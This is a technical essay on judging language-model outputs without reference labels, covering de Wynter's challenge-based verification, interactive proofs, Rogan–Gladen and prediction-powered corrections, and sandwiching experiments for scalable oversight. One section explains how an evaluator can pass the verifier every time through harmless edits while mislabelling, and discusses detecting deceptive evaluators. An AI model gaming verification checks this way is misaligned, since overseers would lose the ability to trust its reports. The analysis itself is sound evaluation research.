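The theorem is stated as an upper limit on expected accuracy, but the proof puts an upper limit on the errors, which would make it a lower limit on accuracy. The proof also assumes that the evaluator lies on exactly the items it mislabels. If so, users should flip every failed label, but the assumption is false when most of the failed labels are correct. For GPT-4.1 with φ = 0.7 and three rounds, the formula gives 92.6%, about 20 points above the measured accuracy.

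As a baseline, de Wynter combined the marks of GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen. Averaging the marks gave 80.6% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the No-Data Algorithm and 75.5% for a majority vote. He objects that such ensembles don't measure trust. With the right rubric, the three models' κ was about 0.39, which is poor agreement by a common convention, and users without references can't tell whether 0.39 is good enough for their task. With the different rubric, κ fell to zero, but the models still agreed on 37% of items and the majority vote scored 61.6%. He considers this a sign that false claims can mislead the vote.

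The objection to κ is fair, but it also applies to the success rate. A user who sees a success rate of 86% needs to know what that figure usually means, but on the binary strings, a rate of 100% occurred with 62% accuracy and a rate of 81% with almost perfect accuracy. De Wynter also tested the West Frisian replies with three labels instead of two. GPT-4.1 was 71.8% accurate before the algorithm, but its success rate was only 35% to 39%. The theory doesn't explain such a drop, because both challenges compare rubric answers, which don't depend on how the aggregator turns them into labels. One possible cause is that the prompt for writing the paraphrase includes the label.

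### What a pass shows about the label

The evaluator commits to a label in each round, but neither challenge checks it, because the verifier has no correct label to compare it with. The verifier instead compares the rubric answers for *x* and *x*′. If the answers match, the two items have the same true label, because *f* = σ*C*, but the verifier still doesn't know what that label is.

An evaluator can therefore pass by making a harmless edit. Swapping the last two characters of 0110101110 gives 0110101101, which still has six ones, starts with a zero and contains 10101, so it passes both challenges. A program that made such edits, checked them against the public rubric and labelled every string 0 would have a success rate of 100% and, on a balanced set, an accuracy of 50%. If it instead worked out the majority vote and gave the opposite label, its success rate would still be 100%, but its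 accuracy would be zero.

The decision tree worked similarly, though it was not designed to cheat. The tree produced the labels, but a separate generator with access to the rubric produced the similar strings. De Wynter remarks that this generator convinces the verifier every time. About 188 of the tree's 498 labels were wrong, and all of the wrong ones passed, whereas an error rate of (1/4)³ would have let through about three.

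The argument that swapped labels limit what anyone can learn from agreement applies here too. Suppose the true aggregator were the minority vote rather than the majority vote. Every true label would flip, and the tree's accuracy would be 37.8% instead of 62.2%. But the rubric answers, the similar strings and the outcome of every challenge would stay the same, so the verifier can't use the success rate to distinguish the two cases, however many rounds it runs.

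De Wynter's proof avoids this conclusion by treating any evaluator that can pass both challenges as knowing *f*. That step needs an argument, since σ is the only part of *f* that the evaluator doesn't receive, and neither challenge involves it. The verifier could ask for a separate label for *x*′ and require it to match the label for *x*. This would catch some inconsistent evaluators, but not the program that labels everything 0. A verifier that knew σ could check the label directly, but with σ and the rubric it could also label the items itself.

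De Wynter anticipates part of the objection. He writes that accepting a label means only that the challenges establish its correctness with some probability. He also says that an evaluator with low accuracy and a high success rate is probably "not lying; just wrong", and that high accuracy with a low success rate indicates deception. On this reading, the success rate is closer to a measure of honesty. But o3-mini had a success rate of 55% with near-perfect labels and no deception, and he attributes Qwen's low success rate with the right rubric to inability. A user without references sees only the success rate, and so can't tell a correct evaluator from an honestly mistaken one.

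He excludes lucky guessers, but not evaluators that handle the rubric well and still give the wrong label, which are the harder case for his method.

### The rubric and the verifier

In the West Frisian experiment, the prompt gave the model the aggregator by telling it to give a final score of zero if any criterion scored zero. A judge might still not know whether a reply met the criteria, for example whether its grammar was good. The rubric challenge is informative only if the verifier knows this, but the evaluator and verifier were both GPT-4.1. Suppose a reply has a wrong verb ending that GPT-4.1 treats as correct. As evaluator, it accepts the reply and writes a paraphrase with the same kind of mistake. As verifier, it then judges the grammar of both texts to be good, so the evaluator passes.

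The figures suggest this happened often. GPT-4.1's answers on the individual criteria were 89.5% accurate on average. If it had been equally accurate on all six, and its errors on a reply had been independent of its errors on the paraphrases, it would often have given the two texts different answers. The success rate would then have been about 30% at most, even for faithful paraphrases. The actual rate was 86%, so its errors on the paraphrases must largely have repeated its errors on the originals. Much of the success rate therefore measured consistency, which a team can also test by rewording replies itself.

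A better verifier would help, as it did with Qwen. GPT-4.1 had some skill in West Frisian that Qwen lacked, and could use it to mark Qwen's paraphrases. But a team with reason to trust the stronger model could use it as the judge, unless it cost too much to run on every reply. A team without such a reason would have the same problem with the verifier that it had with the evaluator.

De Wynter had grounds for trusting GPT-4.1 because he had human labels. Before the experiment, he used them to choose the prompts that worked best, both for the final labels and for the separate criteria. He calls this unrealistic, since users wouldn't have such data, and says he did it to have something to compare the algorithm's results with. For the binary strings, he also set φ from error rates he had measured with known labels. When he compares the algorithm with ensembles, he says one advantage is that no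 parameter needs calibration. That is roughly true for the success rate, which hardly changed with φ, but he had used labels to choose the prompts.

De Wynter denies that judging language models with language models is circular in itself. He replies that the verifier was tuned on one task and then assessed an unknown model on another, and that the resulting accuracies were close to those he measured with known labels. This answers the charge that the verifier has no independent support. But that support comes from known labels, and a team that uses the verifier for another language has to assume that it will work as well there. De Wynter grants that it remains unclear what the results measure when both the verifier and the model it assesses are language models.

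### When the verifier can check the answer

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit and colleagues proposed a method that avoids this difficulty for some tasks. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), their self-proving models demonstrate to a fixed, hand-designed verifier that their outputs are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adds that this verifier checks each answer as the trained model produces it.

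Finding a greatest common divisor is an example of a task where such a check works. Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, along with the equation 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The verifier first confirms that 6 divides both numbers. The equation then proves that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side, and therefore 6. The verifier would reject an answer of 12, which doesn't divide 30, and an answer of 3, which has no matching equation because integer multiples of 84 and 30 always add up to a multiple of 6.

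The verifier needs no reference answer here, and it doesn't matter how the model found its answer, because somebody can define exactly what makes an answer correct and a short program can check it. The West Frisian team could do this for code syntax, but it has no such definition of good grammar.

For properties that a program can't check, the verifier has to do some of the evaluation itself. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) considers a developer who claims a certain average result for a model, such as its accuracy, and a verifier, called the auditor here, who doesn't trust the developer. In the paper's simplest protocol, the auditor chooses a sample, the developer reports the result for each item, and the auditor checks that the average fits the claim and rescores a few of the items. Let *g* be the gap between the largest error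 the auditor will tolerate in a claim and the smallest error the auditor must catch. The developer evaluates a number of items proportional to 1/*g*², and the auditor evaluates a number proportional to 1/*g*.

This can save the auditor a lot of scoring. If at least 5% of the developer's reported results are false, an auditor who rescores 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding a false one. An auditor working alone might have to score about 400 items to estimate the average to within five points. But Couteau and colleagues also prove that the auditor's share can't shrink below the order of 1/*g*, whatever questions the auditor asks. Their proof applies when the results could be anything. It wouldn't apply to a verifier that could derive the results from a rubric, but such a verifier could already evaluate the items itself.

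They also allow for honest disagreement, as when a developer's annotators and an auditor's read the same rubric differently. Their protocol for this case works if *g* is more than twice the average disagreement. So if the West Frisian team's speaker and an honest developer's speaker would disagree on 5% of replies, the team could use the protocol to catch a claim of 90% accuracy if the true figure were 75%, but not if it were 85%.

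## What a small set of references can establish

The West Frisian team can avoid many of these difficulties by paying a native speaker to mark a few replies. If 100 marks cost about $144, 30 would cost about $43.

### Thirty correct marks

Suppose the team draws 30 replies at random, and the judge's mark matches the speaker's on all of them. A judge with 90% accuracy would do this with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2%, and a less accurate judge would do it less often. So if the speaker's marks are correct, the team can say with 95% confidence that its judge is more than about 90% accurate. More generally, if the judge marks all *n* replies correctly, the team can say with the same confidence that the judge's accuracy is above 0.05^(1/*n*).

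A single error weakens the conclusion considerably, because 29 matches out of 30 support only about 85%. The table shows how many random items a team needs to establish a given accuracy with 95% confidence:

| Accuracy to establish | Items needed if there are no errors | Items needed if there is one error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The team has to choose the number of replies in advance. If it keeps adding replies until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. A small test also fails many good judges, since a judge that is 95% accurate has only a 21% chance of getting all 30 right.

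Thirty random replies reveal little about rare kinds of reply. If 1% of customers ask about medicines, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains no replies about medicines. The judge could be wrong about every such reply and still be 99% accurate overall. To measure its accuracy on these replies, the team would have to sample them separately.

The estimate for a rarer label is also less precise, as it was when only 13 of 100 replies were bad. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) used a program to label language models' statements about social groups as fair, unfair or unclassifiable, and compared its labels with a person's on 120 responses. The program recognised 83 of the 91 responses that the person called unfair, so its true rate for those is probably between 84% and 95%. It recognised only 18 of the 25 fair ones, so its true rate for those is probably between 52% and 86%.

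### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Often the team needs to know the share of acceptable replies more than the judge's accuracy. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating such a share from the results of an imperfect screening test. It divides (share the judge accepts + specificity − 1) by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), and it also handles label shift.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 1,000 replies, and the team knows that it accepts 90% of good replies (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of bad ones (its specificity). The estimated share of good replies is

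(0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5 / 0.6 = 83%

If 833 of 1,000 replies are good and 167 are bad, the judge accepts 750 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones, or 800 in total. The textbook confidence interval for the judge's raw 80% acceptance rate runs from 77% to 82%, which excludes the true share of good replies, 83.3%.

The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from references, which adds uncertainty. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled replies, the interval that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends runs from about 75% to 94%. The team would get a narrower interval, about 78% to 88%, if it ignored the judge and had the speaker mark 200 random replies instead.

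The paper works out when a corrected judge does better than the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even with unlimited marks from the judge. When both are 90%, the correction helps only if the true share of good items is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot replies, was good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

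The correction relies on the label-shift assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, though the share of good items may change. The formula's denominator is Youden's *J*, so a wrong assumption can do more harm when *J* is small. A three-point error in the numerator becomes five points when *J* is 0.6, but about 30 points when *J* is 0.1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports low values of *J* for Mistral Large as a judge of answers to biology questions: 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A team that measured the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reused them for the other's would make the wrong correction. In the harder of the paper's two case studies, a comparison with shared error rates confidently favoured the less accurate model.

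The same thing can happen to the West Frisian team if it compares two chatbots. Suppose 80% of the first chatbot's replies are good and 85% of the second's, but the judge accepts 90% of the first's good replies and only 80% of the second's, perhaps because of the second's style. The judge's specificity is 70% for both. If the team uses the judge's error rates on the first chatbot for both, the formula gives 80% good replies for the first and 71% for the second.

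Fiedler recommends that researchers report *J* for each model they evaluate and the difference in *J* between the models, both with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, they shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. If it includes zero, sharing error rates may still be unsafe, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The check also uses some of the labels that sharing would have saved.

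*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two judges to estimate how many labels were wrong in part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs. The estimate depended heavily on where the judges' error rates came from. Rates borrowed from four other image sets gave estimates from 42% to 87%, while rates measured against human labels gave 48%. For all of ImageNet-Hard, the second method gave 40%, reasonably close to the 36% obtained directly from human labels.

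### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It uses the average difference between the human and the judge on the labelled items:

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled items + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on labelled items

Suppose the speaker marks 100 random replies and accepts 83, while the judge accepts 80 of the same 100, wrongly rejecting eight and wrongly accepting five. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore 3 percentage points too low. If the judge also accepts 80% of 1,000 unlabelled replies, adding 3 points gives an estimate that the speaker would accept 83% of them.

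PPI assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items are random samples from the same population. It makes no assumption about why the judge errs, but it can fail when the share of good items differs between the two samples. If the team took its 100 labelled replies from an old test in which only half were good, a judge with the same error rates would have accepted 60% of them. PPI would subtract ten points from the judge's acceptance rate on the new replies and estimate that 70% are good, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 83%. A team that can draw a fresh random sample should prefer PPI. A team with only an old sample may do better with Rogan–Gladen, provided that the error rates have stayed the same.

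For fresh samples, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when samples are large. A tuned version, PPI++, does better still. It starts from the human's average on the labelled items and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's averages on the two sets. If the judge is useless, the best λ is zero and the method relies on the human marks alone. In the example with 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled replies, the best λ is about 0.49, and the methods compare as follows:

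| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human marks alone | 83% | ±7.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 83% | ±11.3 points |
| PPI | 83% | ±7.5 points |
| PPI++ | 83% | ±6.2 points |

Plain PPI is no more precise here than the human marks alone. PPI++ is as precise as about 142 human marks would be, so the judge's 1,100 marks have saved the team from collecting about 42 more human marks.

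In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) found gains of a similar size. They used PPI to estimate the accuracy of five image classifiers, and adding the classifiers' own confidence on unlabelled photographs improved the estimates as much as about 50% more labels would have. On 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, PPI++ helped as much as 20% to 25% more labels would have. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared PPI with another correction, DSL, on four sets of short texts. On average, both gave better estimates than a few expert labels alone. DSL usually did better than PPI, but its results varied more between data sets.

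Some researchers try to make such corrections without any references. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labellers and assumes that their errors are independent after accounting for features such as an item's difficulty. This is a weaker form of the assumption behind the Dawid–Skene method. The paper recommends PPI or DSL instead when people can collect references and the independence assumption is doubtful.

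Neither Rogan–Gladen nor PPI corrects any individual mark. The team would know that about 83% of its replies are good, but not which ones.

### A limit of twice the data

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can't save much labelling when the model it assesses is at least as good as the judge. In that case, *n* human labels combined with any number of the judge's marks are worth at most 2*n* human labels alone.

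The proof has several conditions:

- Each item gets a yes-or-no score.
- The team draws the labelled items uniformly at random.
- The correction is unbiased, which means that its estimates are right on average.
- The judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task.

The proof starts from the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true ones. The best possible gain is

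value of each human label ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

and under the last condition, ρ² can't exceed one half. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 bad replies in 1,000 and the judge makes 100 errors. Even if the judge catches every bad reply, it must also reject 100 good ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth at most 1.8.

The limit applies even to a judge that agrees with the truth 99% of the time, if the model being evaluated succeeds on 99% of items. Dorner and colleagues also show that agreement alone can be a poor guide to ranking. If a team knows only that its judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time for every model, the judge's raw scores reliably rank only models whose true scores are more than 20 points apart.

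In tests on multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, the gain from yes-or-no judgments stayed below two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers raised the gain a little, bringing it slightly above two for one other model.

The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. In the PPI example, the judge is wrong about 13% of the replies and the chatbot fails on 17%, so the limit rises to about 2.6, but the best achievable gain is still only about 1.5. Larger gains are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task, as when a program checks a proposed factorisation. Better sampling may also help, but Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely took the gain above two for the strongest models.

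The result is bad news mainly for teams that hoped to replace most of their annotators when measuring a new model's average score. Halving the annotation bill can still be worthwhile. For the West Frisian team, the limit implies that the same judge will become less useful as the chatbot improves, because the judge's errors will become more common relative to the chatbot's.

### Whether a judge can replace an annotator

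Some teams have no single correct answer to compare with and only want to know whether the judge is as good as the people they would otherwise hire. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator and compare that person's label for each item with the labels of the others.
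2. Compare the judge's label with the same people's labels.
3. Count how often the judge matches them at least as well as the missing annotator does, and how often the reverse is true.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance ε, which reflects the lower cost of the judge.
5. Repeat this for each annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

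Suppose three speakers mark a reply 1, 1 and 0, and the judge marks it 1. If we leave out the third speaker, the judge matches both remaining speakers and the third speaker matches neither, so the judge wins. If we leave out the first speaker instead, the judge and the first speaker each match one of the remaining two, and the tie counts for both.

On nine of ten data sets, at least one language model passed with at least one kind of prompt. This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers tried six models and four prompting techniques, and with that many attempts, one will sometimes pass by luck. ε also allows a judge to pass when it is slightly worse than the people.

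*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's label, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. About 100 items are often enough. In real data, language models passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

Neither test needs correct labels, so neither can show that the judge knows them. A judge will score well if it shares the speakers' mistakes and lose marks where it avoids them. A pass supports the claim that the team would lose little by using the judge in place of one more such speaker.

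### References that are partial, planted or late

Sometimes people can tell that items share a label without knowing what the label is. *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2021) applies this to malware, which analysts sort into families of programs derived from the same code. A full analysis of one file can take an expert ten hours or more, but a program can quickly find files that are nearly identical.

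Suppose five files belong to one unknown family, and a classifier assigns three to family A and two to family B. At most three of those labels can be correct. Adding up the number of files with the most common label in each group, then dividing by the total number of files, gives an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy. The same groups give a lower limit on precision, which in this setting measures how well the classifier avoids mixing families under one label. If seven of the ten files it labels "family A" are nearly identical, at least seven of the ten belong together, though A may be the wrong name for them.

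The grouping has to be reliable. Joyce and colleagues grouped files with peHash, a fingerprint of a Windows program's structure. In an earlier check of about 275,000 files, antivirus labels conflicted within 604 of about 32,000 groups, but manual analysis found no unrelated files in any of them. Joyce and colleagues still allow for errors in 1% of the files, which loosens each limit by one percentage point.

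These limits can show that a classifier is bad but not that it is good. For example, a program that puts every file in the same family never splits a group, so its upper limit is 100%. The method is also less useful for the West Frisian team, which has only two labels. The judge will always give at least half of a group the same label, so the upper limit can't fall below 50%.

Planting items with known answers among the unknown ones also works well for catching careless annotators. An annotator who reads half the items carefully and guesses on the rest will be right about 75% of the time, and has only a 0.3% chance of getting all 20 of 20 planted items right. The planted items must look like the others, or the annotator may take extra care with them. They should also be as hard as the others, which is difficult because people tend to plant items whose answers are obvious.

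A language model that marks each reply separately doesn't get tired, so planted replies add less to an ordinary test. They can still reveal a change over time. If the company that provides the judge updates the model, the team may see the judge's score on the planted replies drop.

Other references arrive late. Joyce and colleagues note that antivirus labels can take almost a year to stabilise, so an evaluator may have to wait until next year to properly score a classifier's labels from this year. By then the malware will have changed, and perhaps the classifier too. Late references may also cover only some cases. A bank learns whether borrowers repay only if it lends to them, so it may never discover which of its rejections were mistakes. Complaints from West Frisian customers would have a similar gap, since customers won't complain about wrong answers they don't notice.

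### Testing methods by hiding the references

Researchers who propose a method for working without references usually test it on a task that has them. They hide the references, run the method, and then score the result against them. Boyeau and colleagues, for example, kept the labels on a small random part of a labelled data set, treated the rest as unlabelled, and averaged their results over 250 such splits.

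"Sandwiching" applies the same idea to people who supervise a model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) builds on a 2021 proposal by Cotra to choose a task that the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts have to complete the task with the model's help and reach justified confidence in their answers. Comparing their answers with the experts' then shows how well they did. In the first experiment, people answered two sets of hard questions by conversing with a language model. The paper describes the results as imperfect but surprisingly good.

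Researchers have since used the design for other tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who ask a model to write software they couldn't check themselves. It measures success by how close non-experts come to the results experts would get.

If a method succeeds when tested against hidden references, that is evidence for the method, because it could have failed. How far that evidence applies to a task without references depends on why the references are missing. West Frisian lacks them mostly because nobody has paid for them, so a method that works in other small languages has a fair chance of working there too. The inference is much weaker for a task that no expert can do, because every sandwiching experiment needs experts to score it, and so all the successes come from tasks that somebody could already do.

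The arithmetic of the 30 replies also applies to tasks. If researchers draw ten tasks at random and a method works on all of them, they can say with 95% confidence that it works on more than about 74% of such tasks. But the sample excludes tasks without references, because researchers couldn't score them. Researchers could check whether a method gets worse as the tasks with hidden references get harder. For a task beyond any expert, they would still have to assume that the trend continues past the hardest task they could score.
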